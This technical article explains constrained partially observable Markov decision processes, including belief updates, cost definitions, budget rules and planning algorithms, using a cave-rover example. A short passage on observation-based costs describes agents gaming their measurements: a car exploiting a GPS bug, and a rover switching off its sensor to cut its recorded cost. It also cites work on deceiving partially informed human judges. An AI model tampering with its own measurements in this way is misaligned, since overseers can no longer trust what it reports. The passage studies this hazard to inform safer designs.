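# Safety constraints whose costs depend on hidden state: constrained partially observable Markov decision processes

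## Decisions, beliefs and costs when the state is hidden

A constrained partially observable Markov decision process, or constrained POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices to earn reward and must keep some measure of harm under a limit, without seeing the full state of the world. The harm might be collisions, worn-out equipment or the side effects of a treatment. Both reward and harm depend on the hidden state, which consists of facts the agent can only infer. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning theory, gives the examples of a medical decision-support system that has to infer a disease from symptoms and laboratory results, and a dialogue agent that has to infer a user's intent from their words.

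Karl Johan Åström described the general framework, without a constraint, in 1965, and operations researchers developed it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) then brought their techniques into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. The constrained version came later and adds a cost function and a limit on cost. Much depends on exactly how that limit is defined.

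### The model and the belief

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define a POMDP over sets of states S, actions A and observations O. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′. The observation function Z(s′, a, o) gives the probability that the agent then receives observation o. A reward function R(s, a) scores each action in each state, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. An initial belief b₀ assigns a probability to every state before the agent acts.

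At each step, the world is in some state s. The agent picks an action a and earns the reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′. The agent then receives an observation o, which carries some information about s′, but it sees neither s nor s′.

The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each history, or a probability distribution over actions if the agent may randomise. Because histories keep growing, planners usually compress them into a belief: a probability b(s) for each state s, given the history. When the agent takes action a and receives observation o, Bayes' theorem turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

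b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by Z shifts probability toward the states that make the observation likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a rover in a cave that must reach the end of one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5. Tunnel B is known to be clear. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, which the model records as a cost of 10, and driving over clear ground costs nothing. The rover has a terrain sensor that is right 80% of the time, and the designer wants to keep the expected total cost at or below 5.

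Rocks do not move, so the transition part of the formula changes nothing and only the sensor reading changes the rover's belief. If the sensor reports "rocky", the report is a correct alarm with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and a false alarm with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 before the reading is taken. The rover therefore gets a "rocky" report half the time, and its belief that tunnel A is rocky rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A "clear" report lowers it to 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. If the rover could take a second reading with an independent error, two "rocky" reports would raise the belief to about 0.94, while one report of each kind would return it to 0.5 in either order. Those two orders are different histories that lead to the same belief, so the difference between them doesn't affect predictions about what lies in the tunnel.

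### Cost and the limit on it

The cost function C(s, a) gives the cost of taking action a when the world is really in state s. The agent does not know s, so at the moment of choice it can only work with an average, the belief cost:

C(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) C(s, a)

For tunnel A this comes to 0.5 × 10 = 5 before any report, 8 after a "rocky" report and 2 after a "clear" one. For tunnel B it is always 0. On any single run through tunnel A, the rover incurs a cost of 10 if its wheels hit rocks and 0 if they don't, so it never incurs a cost of 5, 8 or 2.

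Because of that gap, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) replaces the plain average with conditional value at risk, which here means the average cost over the worst fraction of the belief. The plain average can mask dangerous states when the agent gives them only modest probability. After a "clear" report, for example, the ordinary belief cost of tunnel A is 2, but the worst fifth of that belief is the case in which the tunnel is rocky after all, and the average cost there is 10. The designer chooses the fraction, and choosing the whole belief gives the ordinary average.

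The standard constrained POMDP requires the expected total cost over all steps, starting from the initial belief and with later costs discounted by γ, to be no greater than a limit ĉ. There can be several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. For the rover, ĉ is 5 and discounting doesn't matter. Entering tunnel A without consulting the sensor has an expected cost of exactly 5, so it meets the limit.

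Definitions differ in whether they assign costs to beliefs or to true states. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) sums the costs of beliefs, whereas *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) sums the costs of the true states. The expected totals at the start are equal, because averaging over the states that fit each history, and then over the histories, is the same as averaging over the states directly. This depends on the belief being correct, and in practice the belief is often an approximation. Zaccaria and colleagues' method, for example, bases its belief on only a window of recent observations and actions.

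Even when the totals agree, the cost recorded on a single run can also differ from the true cost. Jamgochian and colleagues' planner reduces its budget at each step by the expected cost of the action just taken, because it does not observe the true cost. A rover with such a budget that enters tunnel A after a "clear" report will deduct 2, even if it has just wrecked its wheels.

### Why a limit and not a penalty

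Instead of setting a limit, a designer could subtract a penalty for damage from the reward. Suppose tunnel A gives g more reward than tunnel B, and each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ. The rover then enters tunnel A after a "clear" report if g is more than 2λ, and after a "rocky" report if g is more than 8λ. Neither condition depends on the limit of 5. For the rover to enter only after a "clear" report, the designer has to set λ between g/8 and g/2, and revisit that choice whenever the far end of tunnel A changes in value.

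Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about deep learning generally. A fixed penalty coefficient sets how much performance is traded for progress on the requirement, but it doesn't directly set the level that the system ends up meeting. Finding a tolerable coefficient can take a lot of computation. In one example, which required removing at least half of a neural network's parameters, a systematic search needed seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. They also worry about accountability, because a developer who raises a stated limit has visibly relaxed the requirement, while one who lowers a coefficient appears to be doing routine tuning.

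Their remaining argument is that for some problems no coefficient works. One example is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead does not give this point for any value of c. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which gives up more performance than the limit requires.

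This last argument is probably weaker for constrained POMDPs than for neural networks. If policies may randomise, mixing them gives intermediate levels of cost. Zaccaria and colleagues prove, for their finite-window model, that if some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, there is a coefficient for which the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. Lagrangian methods search for this coefficient during training. As Ramirez and colleagues describe, they raise it while the cost exceeds the limit and lower it when there is slack. So the algorithm often still uses a penalty, but the designer specifies the limit instead of the coefficient.

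Another option is to penalise only the excess over the limit. This keeps the limit in the formula, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. But in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, these penalties often need large or problem-specific coefficients, according to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning. This can make training noisier and the resulting behaviour overly conservative. A constraint does not solve every problem either. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference better, that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a system that meets its limit on training data may exceed it on new data.

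### Who cannot see the state

The rover has no direct access to the state when it acts. Its designer and the person who later judges the damage may not have access to it either, but these are separate gaps in information.

In Zaccaria and colleagues' model, every step has a true cost, but the policy can use only past observations and actions, not the costs themselves. This exclusion matters because a rover that could observe a cost of 10 would know at once that it was driving on rocks. Without that information, an agent can satisfy or break a limit on the true state without knowing it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) similarly notes that when a goal refers to real states but the policy depends only on observations, the agent may reach the goal without realising it.

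How much the designer knows about the true state and cost depends on where the training data come from. In a simulator, the designer places the rocks and can read the true cost of every run. Researchers call this privileged information when the deployed agent doesn't have it. With logs from a real cave, the designer may have only the sensor's reports. Even an exact model doesn't reveal the hidden state. Ho and colleagues' planner is given the exact odds of rocks, reliability of the sensor and cost of damage, but not whether tunnel A is rocky today.

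The person judging harm may also see only part of the state, like an operator who sees the rover's route on a screen but not its wheels. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns what to aim for from people's choices between samples of behaviour. In the paper's model, the agent, unlike the rover, sees the full state, while the human sees only observations and has to form a belief about what happened.

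An automated judge can be in the same position. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) models a reward function that receives its own observation of the state, separate in principle from the agent's. If they shared one observation, the agent would have some reason not to corrupt it, because doing so would also corrupt the agent's own information, but separate observations remove that reason.

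### True cost, belief cost and observation cost

A designer can attach the cost to the true state, to the agent's belief or to the observations alone. In the rover example, the true cost of entering tunnel A is 10 if it contains rocks, whatever the sensor reported. The belief cost of entering after a "rocky" report is 8, whether or not there are rocks. An observation cost is defined on the report alone, and might be 10 for entering after "rocky" and 0 for entering after "clear". The table shows the cost under each definition for a rover that takes one reading and then enters tunnel A regardless of the result.

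| Tunnel A | Sensor report | Share of runs | True cost | Belief cost | Observation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rocky | "rocky" | 40% | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| rocky | "clear" | 10% | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| clear | "rocky" | 10% | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| clear | "clear" | 40% | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All three costs average 5 over many runs. The true cost and the belief cost have the same average whatever the odds of rocks, as long as the rover's model is correct. The observation cost matches them here only because the odds are even. If tunnel A were rocky with probability 0.3, the sensor would still report "rocky" in 38% of runs, and the observation cost would average 3.8 against a true average of 3. Even with even odds, the three costs differ on single runs. In one run out of ten, for example, the rover damages its wheels after a "clear" report, and the observation cost is zero.

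Observation costs are attractive because anyone with the sensor log can compute them, but they depend on what the sensors record rather than on the hidden state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. A rover under an observation cost could lower its recorded cost more crudely, by switching the sensor off.

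One proposed remedy is to base the score on the agent's belief, an idea that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* traces to a suggestion by Bill Hibbard in 2012. Observations then serve only to keep the belief accurate, and a picture taped over the camera should not fool an agent that remembers taping it there. But the score now depends on how the agent encodes its belief. One predictive model may write 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring rule built for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. This problem does not arise for the rover, whose belief has labelled states, but it can arise when the belief is the internal state of a neural network.

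### When the limit has to hold

Even with the cost and the limit fixed, there are three main views of what the constraint should require. A constraint at the start requires only that the expected total cost, computed once from the initial belief, stay within the limit, so low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. A constraint at every belief requires the expected cost or risk to stay within the limit after each history the agent can reach, so the agent may not take tunnel A after a "rocky" report, which raises that tunnel's cost to 8. An almost-sure constraint requires failure to have probability zero. If hitting rocks counts as failure, this constraint forbids tunnel A from the start, because no number of noisy reports can rule out rocks completely.

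Ho and colleagues favour applying the constraint at every belief. They object that if it applies only at the start, an agent following an optimal policy can drive into tunnel A even after a "rocky" report, and that forbidding every violation may be too cautious for an agent that is always somewhat unsure of its state.

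## The first view: limit the expected cost from the start

The standard constrained POMDP takes the first of these views. The planner chooses a policy π to solve this problem, in which both expectations start from the initial belief b₀:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ĉ

*Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) gave an early exact method, but it required the limit on expected cost to hold for every possible starting state. *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) applied the limit only at a single initial belief, as later planners also do.

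### Cost as a budget

This view suits harms that add up over many runs. Both papers use the example of radio devices that borrow frequencies allocated to a primary user. Regulators cap the rate at which the borrowers may collide with the primary user, and an expected cost expresses a rate directly. Kim and colleagues add the example of a telephone agent that books flights. If each failed booking costs 1, the limit sets a minimum success rate, which dialogue designers understand better than a value function.

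In *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues (2015) explain why they don't limit the actual cost of each run. Such a limit would be an almost-sure constraint, meaning it must hold with probability 1. Designers can rarely rule out a crash or system failure completely, so often no policy qualifies, or the only ones that do accomplish little of the agent's task. Poupart and colleagues suggest limiting the probability of disaster instead, which the standard model can already do. The designer gives undesirable states a cost of 1 and all others 0, ends the run at the first undesirable state, and turns off discounting. The expected total cost then equals the probability of failure, so a limit of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to 1%.

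An expected-cost limit also lets the agent take on cost where it brings the most reward. Suppose the rover always takes one sensor reading and its limit is 3 instead of 5. Entering tunnel A after a "clear" report adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the expected total cost, and entering after a "rocky" report adds 0.5 × 8 = 4. Each report comes up half the time, so either entry adds g/2 to the expected reward. The reward per unit of cost is therefore g/2 after "clear" and only g/8 after "rocky". The best policy always enters after "clear", which uses 1 of the allowed cost, and uses the other 2 by entering with probability 0.5 after "rocky". Its expected gain over tunnel B is 0.75g, but it sometimes knowingly enters after a "rocky" report, which Ho and colleagues object to.

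In a planning experiment by Zaccaria and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe cells, guided by noisy observations that can look the same in different places. Without a limit, the planned policy earned a reward of 3.898 at an expected cost of 1.302. With a limit of about 0.692, it earned 3.426 at an expected cost of 0.684, which is 12% less reward for almost half the cost. Under the limit, the agent tended to keep to the edge of the grid instead of using the central corridor. An agent that could see the state earned 4.162 under the same limit, more than the agent with noisy observations earned without one, so in this grid poor information reduced the reward more than the limit did.

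### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A rover that can't randomise has only four policies for tunnel A: never enter, enter only after a "clear" reading, enter only after a "rocky" reading, or always enter. Their expected costs are 0, 1, 4 and 5 respectively. Under a limit of 3, the best of these is to enter only after "clear", which gains g/2 and uses only a third of the limit. If the rover always enters after "clear" and randomises after "rocky", it can reach any expected cost between 1 and 5.

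Randomising can still help when a problem has infinitely many beliefs, though this was not obvious. Isom and colleagues looked only for deterministic policies, citing results that these are sufficient in constrained problems with a continuous range of states. Kim and colleagues pointed out that such results require probability to be spread smoothly over the states. A constrained POMDP doesn't meet this condition, because it starts from a single belief, and each action and observation then lead to a single new belief.

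Their counterexample is small enough to check by hand. An agent starts with an opportunity it can take once, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Waiting has no cost, but at each step the opportunity disappears with probability 0.1, and the agent can't tell whether this has happened. Trying to take the opportunity after it has disappeared still has a cost of 1 but gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9 and the cost limit is 0.95.

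Cashing in immediately costs 1, which is over the limit, so a deterministic agent has to wait one step. Waiting lowers the discounted cost to 0.9 and the expected reward to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that may randomise can cash in immediately with probability 0.95 and otherwise never cash in. Its expected reward and expected cost are both 0.95.

The best policy usually needs only a little randomness. Kim and colleagues note that when the agent sees the state, an optimal policy needs at most one extra action per limit, counted over all states. With one limit, it needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. Still, Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022) found that deterministic policies tended to collect less reward than randomised ones over infinite horizons. Some designers may accept that loss because, under a randomised policy, two identical rovers with identical "rocky"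 reports could act differently, and only one would damage its wheels.

### Building plans backwards

Dynamic programming builds long plans out of short ones. A plan specifies what to do now and after each later observation. For any plan, the planner can compute the expected reward from each possible state and store the results as a vector. The plan's value at a belief is the average of the vector's entries, weighted by the belief. Isom and colleagues store a second vector for each plan, containing its expected cost from each state.

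Each round of their method makes every plan one step longer by choosing a first action and attaching an existing plan to each observation that could follow. The number of plans grows very quickly, so the method discards any plan that is not the best one within the limit at some belief. This check is harder than in an ordinary POMDP because a plan with a higher reward beats another only at beliefs where it also meets the limit. Isom and colleagues encode this condition with yes-or-no variables, which turns a linear program into a slower mixed-integer one.

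Kim and colleagues found a second flaw in this check, besides the lack of randomisation. The check applies the limit to every partial plan, although the problem limits only the whole plan, so Isom and colleagues' planner is stricter than the problem requires. Suppose the limit is 5 and one continuation costs 20 regardless of the state. If the agent reaches that point in one run out of ten, the continuation adds only 2 to the expected total, but the planner still discards it.

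The exact correction has to compare each plan with every mixture of other plans, and it is very slow. On an alarm problem with three states, Kim and colleagues could not run it for more than five steps. Their practical method works with a sample of beliefs and pairs each one with the budget that remains, which they call the admissible cost:

dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ, aₜ)) ÷ γ

After each action, the planner subtracts the action's belief cost from the budget and divides the result by γ, because later costs are discounted. At each pair of belief and budget, it solves a small linear program to find the best mixture of plans that stays within the budget. With one cost limit, the mixture never needs more than two plans. Using 50 such pairs, the method could handle a flight-booking problem with 1,945 states, in which the agent misheard the customer 20% of the time. Under tighter limits on wrong tickets,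 the agent took more turns to gather information before buying a ticket.

Two shortcuts make this speed possible. The planner gives each possible observation a proportional share of the remaining budget, which removes some of its freedom to allow less cost on one history and more on another. It also estimates costs from the sampled beliefs alone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can exceed the limit as a result, and suggest using upper bounds on cost where exceeding it would be serious.

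### Counting how often each choice occurs

Poupart and colleagues avoid building plans altogether. They describe a policy by numbers y(b, a), each the expected number of times that the agent holds belief b and takes action a, with later times discounted. Reward and cost are then simple weighted sums:

maximise Σ y(b, a) R(b, a) subject to Σ y(b, a) C(b, a) ≤ ĉ

Further equations require the agent to act at each belief exactly as often as it arrives there. Everything is linear in y, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. For the rover with a limit of 3, the solution is 0.5 for entering tunnel A after "clear", and 0.25 each for tunnels A and B after "rocky". The expected cost is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3. Dividing tunnel A's 0.25 by the 0.5 total for "rocky" recovers the policy of entering tunnel A half the time after "rocky".

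The program needs one variable for each pair of reachable belief and action, and most problems have too many beliefs to list. Poupart and colleagues therefore keep a finite set of beliefs, which includes complete certainty about each state, and treat any other belief as a mixture of those in the set. For example, a belief that tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.8 could become an 80% chance of being sure that it is rocky and a 20% chance of being sure that it is clear. This approximation treats the rover as if it were about to learn more than it will, so the calculated reward is never below the true optimum.

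Unlike the calculated reward, which is optimistic, the calculated cost can be too high or too low. Poupart and colleagues prove that the policy's true expected cost may be above or below the limit even when the calculated cost meets it. Because the policy has a finite form, they can compute its expected cost exactly from the model by solving a system of linear equations. If that cost is too high, they give the program a lower limit and search for the value at which the exact cost meets the original limit. They also add beliefs to the set until the optimistic reward and the policy's actual reward are close enough.

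### A price on cost

Every linear program that maximizes one quantity has a dual, a second linear program that minimizes another quantity and reaches the same optimal value. In Poupart and colleagues' dual, each kind of cost has one weight that applies at every belief. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier λ from the discussion of penalties, and it sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of that cost.

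For the rover with a limit of 3, the right price is g/8. After a "clear" report, entering tunnel A is worth g − 2 × g/8 = 0.75g, so the rover enters. After a "rocky" report, entering is worth g − 8 × g/8 = 0, so the rover is indifferent. The price therefore shows that the rover should randomise after a "rocky" report, but it does not determine the odds, which must be set so that the expected cost is exactly 3. At a slightly lower price the rover always enters and its expected cost is 5, while at a slightly higher price it enters only after a "clear" report and its expected cost is 1. An algorithm that adjusts the price and picks the single best action each time will switch between these two policies.

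The designer can also use the price to see how much expected reward a higher limit would add. Raising the rover's limit from 3 to 4 would add g/8.

### Searching while the agent acts

The methods above prepare a policy in advance, which has so far limited them to fairly small problems. Online planners search only from the agent's current belief and repeat the search after every real action. Most build on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures by random simulation. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes a widely used version in which each simulation draws a possible state from the belief, chooses actions, and uses a simulator to generate the next state and observation. The search stores its results in a tree of histories, with a visit count and an estimated value at each branch.

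In 2018, Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, added a cost limit to this search. Their planner, CC-POMCP, needs only a simulator that it can query, not the full table of probabilities. At each history h it picks the action with the highest value of

Q_R(h, a) − λ Q_C(h, a) + κ √(log N(h) ÷ N(h, a))

Here Q_R and Q_C are the estimated future reward and cost, N is the number of visits, and κ sets the strength of a bonus for actions the search has seldom tried. Between simulations, the planner compares the estimated cost at the root of the tree with the limit and adjusts λ accordingly. This is dual ascent, which Lagrangian methods also use in training. After the agent acts, the planner updates the belief and the remaining budget, then searches again.

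This scheme fails with continuous observations because the same reading never occurs twice, so every branch would be visited only once. Two later planners, CPFT-DPW and CPOMCPOW, solve this with progressive widening, which adds new branches to a node slowly as its visits accumulate. CPFT-DPW searches over beliefs, while CPOMCPOW searches over sampled states.

Benchmark scores for the same method can vary a lot between papers. In the LightDark test, a robot on a line has to reach a goal near 0 but is unsure of its own position. It can get better readings near position 10, but every step beyond position 12 adds a cost of 1, and the expected total cost is limited to 0.1. Jamgochian and colleagues report average rewards of 5.9 for CPFT-DPW and −9.2 for CPOMCPOW, both within the limit. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024)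 reports 30.3 for CPOMCPOW on a LightDark problem with the same limit. Differences in tuning and the amount of search probably explain much of the gap, so a low score in one paper is weak evidence against a method.

### Safe only in the long run

In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) make three objections to these searches. One is that dual ascent meets the limit only once the search has converged. Convergence can take unlimited time, but a robot must act after a finite number of simulations. They tested this on their own version of LightDark, which has a cliff and a pit, with only 15 simulations per decision. A version of CPFT-DPW crashed in 16 of 70 runs. Their own planner, which deletes any action that leads to an unsafe belief, crashed in none, but its average reward was lower (−115 against −76).

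They also object that the searches enforce the limit only at the root. This is what the first view requires, but it causes trouble when the agent replans. Suppose the rover has a limit of 3 and the reading uses none of the budget. Before the reading, the best plan is to enter tunnel A half the time after "rocky", at a belief cost of 4. After a "rocky" report, the planner starts a new search with that belief at the root and a budget of 3, which allows it to enter only three times in eight. The new search ignores the saving after "clear" that the original plan relied on. The planner has therefore made its first decision on a false assumption about its own later behaviour. Over many runs, the rover uses an average of 2.5 of its budget and gains about 0.69g, instead of 3 and 0.75g.

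Their remaining objection is that bad actions distort the estimates. Tree search has to try these actions to learn that they are bad, and the results stay in the averages. A safe route past an obstacle then looks dangerous because its average includes trials that swerved into the obstacle. In a simulation of a robot vacuum cleaner with a forbidden area, neither planner entered the area in 70 runs, but the CPFT-DPW robot moved as far from it as possible and never reached its goal. Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner removes the deleted actions from its averages, and its robot usually ended up near the goal.

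These experiments are more useful for comparing search methods than for judging the first view, because Zhitnikov and Indelman set the cost limit to zero. They note that the averaged constraint is then equivalent to their own. A zero limit also leaves the planner no allowance to use, which removes the main advantage of an expected-cost limit. Requiring complete safety limited their own planner too. In a task where a robot pushes a puck towards a target, requiring every belief to be completely safe prevented all collisions in 20 runs, but the puck never reached the target. When they required a safety probability of only 0.7, 70% of runs were safe and the puck reached the target in 80%.

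### Repairs to the search

Jamgochian and colleagues address the convergence problem by searching over ready-made manoeuvres instead of single actions. In LightDark, one manoeuvre is to approach the light while keeping the risk of overshooting low. Their planner, COBeTS, gives each manoeuvre the remaining cost budget. They prove that if every manoeuvre stays within the budget it is given, the whole policy stays within the limit, however early the search stops. COBeTS averaged 68.6 on LightDark at a cost of 0.027, far better than the two earlier planners it was compared with. It was also the only one to earn positive rewards in two robot-vacuum tasks. However, someone has to design the manoeuvres, and the guarantee fails if any of them can exceed its budget.

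Stocco and colleagues keep the single actions but give every history its own multiplier, in a method called recursive dual ascent. They argue that using one λ for the whole tree makes the search short-sighted, because a high λ keeps it on cautious paths with little reward and a low λ sends it down paths that break the limit. A good plan may need a risky first step followed by caution. In their method, a new history starts with its parent's multiplier, and the search then adjusts it according to whether the estimated future cost from that history exceeds the budget remaining there. In LightDark, 63% of the search went to the best first move, compared with 49% when using a single λ.

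In theory, the first view needs only one multiplier for each kind of cost, as Poupart and colleagues' dual shows. For example, with a cost limit of 1, there might be three plans: a cautious one with reward 1 and cost 0, a middle one with reward 4 and cost 1, and a risky one with reward 10 and cost 2. No multiplier makes the middle plan the best, so a search with a single multiplier will neglect it. But choosing between the other two by a coin toss has an expected cost of 1 and an expected reward of 5.5, which is higher than the middle plan's 4. Separate multipliers help when the search is short or the designer wants to avoid choosing plans at random.

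Stocco and colleagues' results fit this reading. They compared the two kinds of multiplier on three tasks: LightDark, listening for a tiger before opening one of two doors, and storing carbon dioxide underground without leaks. The last column shows the share of runs whose own cost exceeded the limit.

| Task | Limit | Multipliers | Average reward | Average cost | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
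| Tiger | 0.9 | one | −4.83 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Tiger | 0.9 | one per history | −16.17 | 0.30 | 27% |
| LightDark | 0.1 | one | 30.31 | 0.092 | 10% |
| LightDark | 0.1 | one per history | 28.00 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Carbon storage | 0 | one | 3.90 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Carbon storage | 0 | one per history | 3.93 | 0.001 | 90% |

The first view limits only the average cost, and the single multiplier already kept that below the limit in the first two tasks. By that standard, the single multiplier did much better on the tiger task, and the difference in reward on LightDark is well within the margin of error. Stocco and colleagues count the new method's lower violation rates in these tasks as safer outcomes, and many designers would agree. On carbon storage, which had only ten runs and a limit that allowed no cost, both methods went slightly over. The new method also has no guarantee before the search converges,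 as with the single multiplier, and it may converge more slowly because it has many multipliers to adjust.

*Threshold UCT* (2024) estimates the whole trade-off between reward and cost instead of looking for a single weight on cost. It uses curves that record the best combinations of the two, and reports much better results with fewer samples than earlier constrained searches. So far it covers only problems in which the agent can see the state.

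## The second view: hold the limit at every belief the agent can reach

Once the rover has read "rocky", the runs in which it would have read "clear" can no longer happen, and their lower cost doesn't protect its wheels. The second view therefore applies the limit again after every history the agent can reach, so that low-cost histories can't make up for high-cost ones.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that reaches a crowded area or a narrow passage near people. At that point, it is not enough that the collision risk was acceptable on average when the robot set out. They argue that the robot should meet the same requirements from its new position as one just starting. Holding the limit at every belief also avoids the first view's trouble with replanning, because a plan that already meets the limit at the current belief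 can continue.

Holding the limit at every reachable belief lowers the reward. With a limit of 3 and one sensor reading, the rover may enter tunnel A only after a "clear" report, so its expected gain over tunnel B is g/2, compared with 0.75g under the first view. For radio collisions, where a regulator cares only about the overall rate, giving up that reward has no benefit. The second view is still looser than an almost-sure constraint, because the rover may hit rocks even after a "clear" report. According to Ho and colleagues, violations under the second view can happen only because the agent is unsure of the state.

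### A running allowance

Ho and colleagues call their version a recursively constrained POMDP. After every reachable history hₜ, the cost already charged plus the expected cost to come must stay within the original limit:

W(hₜ) + γᵗ V_C(bₜ) ≤ ĉ

W(hₜ) is the sum of the discounted belief costs of the actions so far, and V_C(bₜ) is the policy's expected future cost from the current belief. Rearranging this gives an allowance for future cost. The allowance starts at ĉ and changes like the budget in Kim and colleagues' planner, which subtracts each action's belief cost and divides the rest by γ. For example, if the allowance is 5 and γ is 0.9, an action with a belief cost of 1.4 leaves 3.6 ÷ 0.9 = 4. Ho and colleagues count a policy as admissible only if its expected future cost fits within the allowance after every history it can produce. The designer can also apply this requirement to only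 the first k steps. With k = 1, it covers only the initial belief, as in the first view.

The rover starts with a limit of 5. Reading the sensor uses none of this allowance, so it is still 5 afterwards, which rules out tunnel A after a "rocky" report. But the rover may enter tunnel A without reading the sensor, which gives it a reason not to look.

### Past charges stay fixed

The planner calculates each action's belief cost from the belief the agent held when it acted, and doesn't revise that cost after later observations. Suppose tunnel A has two stretches, either both rocky or both clear, and each costs 5 if rocky. The limit is 6, and the rover enters after a "clear" report, when the probability of rocks is 0.2. The first stretch has a belief cost of 0.2 × 5 = 1, which leaves 5 under the limit. Halfway through, the rover detects rocks and is now certain that both stretches are rocky. Its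 true cost so far is 5, but the planner has counted only 1. The second stretch will add 5, which is still within the limit by the planner's count, so the rover may drive on. If it does, its true cost is 10 and its counted cost is 6.

New information does affect the cost to come. If the limit is 5 instead of 6, the allowance at the halfway point is 4, and the rover has to turn back. If backing out over the same rocks also costs 5, the rover has no admissible option left. The planner has to account for this in advance and keep the rover out of tunnel A, even though the expected cost at the entrance is only 2.

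Revising past charges would make the constraint much stricter. In the original cave, a rover that entered after "clear" and then discovered rocks would have a past cost of 10. That exceeds the limit of 5 whatever the rover does next, so any policy that could lead to this discovery would be inadmissible. For costs that the agent eventually observes, this rule would be close to an almost-sure constraint.

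### Why one best action is enough

The best policy may have to randomise under the first view, but it never has to under Ho and colleagues' constraint, provided that some admissible policy exists. Suppose the limit is 3 and the rover has read "rocky". Entering tunnel A with probability 3/8 has an expected cost of 3, which just fits the allowance. But a history includes the action taken, so the random choice leads to two different histories. If the rover enters, the planner subtracts 8 from the allowance, leaving −5. Future costs can't be negative, so this history breaks the constraint.

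The same argument works for any random choice. Each action a policy might pick has to be admissible by itself, because the lower costs of the alternatives can't offset its cost in the histories that follow it. The planner can therefore replace the random choice with whichever of those actions has the highest expected reward. Ho and colleagues repeat this replacement at every reachable history until no randomness is left.

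This independence between histories also allows dynamic programming. The belief and the allowance together contain all the information about the past that the planner needs, so it can treat each pair as a state. At each pair, it picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost fits the allowance. If no action fits, it assigns the pair an infinite cost so that earlier decisions avoid it. Ho and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the optimal reward, but only if the starting values already identify the pairs that have no admissible policy, and finding those pairs is the main difficulty.

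### The ARCS algorithm

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search (ARCS), handles a single kind of cost. It first approximates the policy with the lowest expected cost, ignoring reward, and keeps it as a fallback. It then builds a tree of histories, storing for each one the belief, the allowance, upper and lower bounds on reward and cost, and how many more steps it can guarantee the constraint for.

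Half the time, ARCS extends the tree along the most promising actions, and otherwise it chooses at random. It then works back towards the root. At each history, it considers only the actions whose cost is guaranteed to stay within the allowance, and chooses the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It also deletes histories whose lowest possible cost exceeds the allowance, along with any action that can lead to such a history. When it stops, the policy is admissible and its reward is within a chosen error of the best possible.

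However, ARCS may never stop, because to guarantee the constraint forever it has to approve the fallback policy at every point where the tree ends. It approves the fallback if the fallback has no expected cost from that point, or if the allowance would cover the fallback's worst one-step cost on every future step. That worst cost is the maximum over all beliefs, including ones the agent will never hold.

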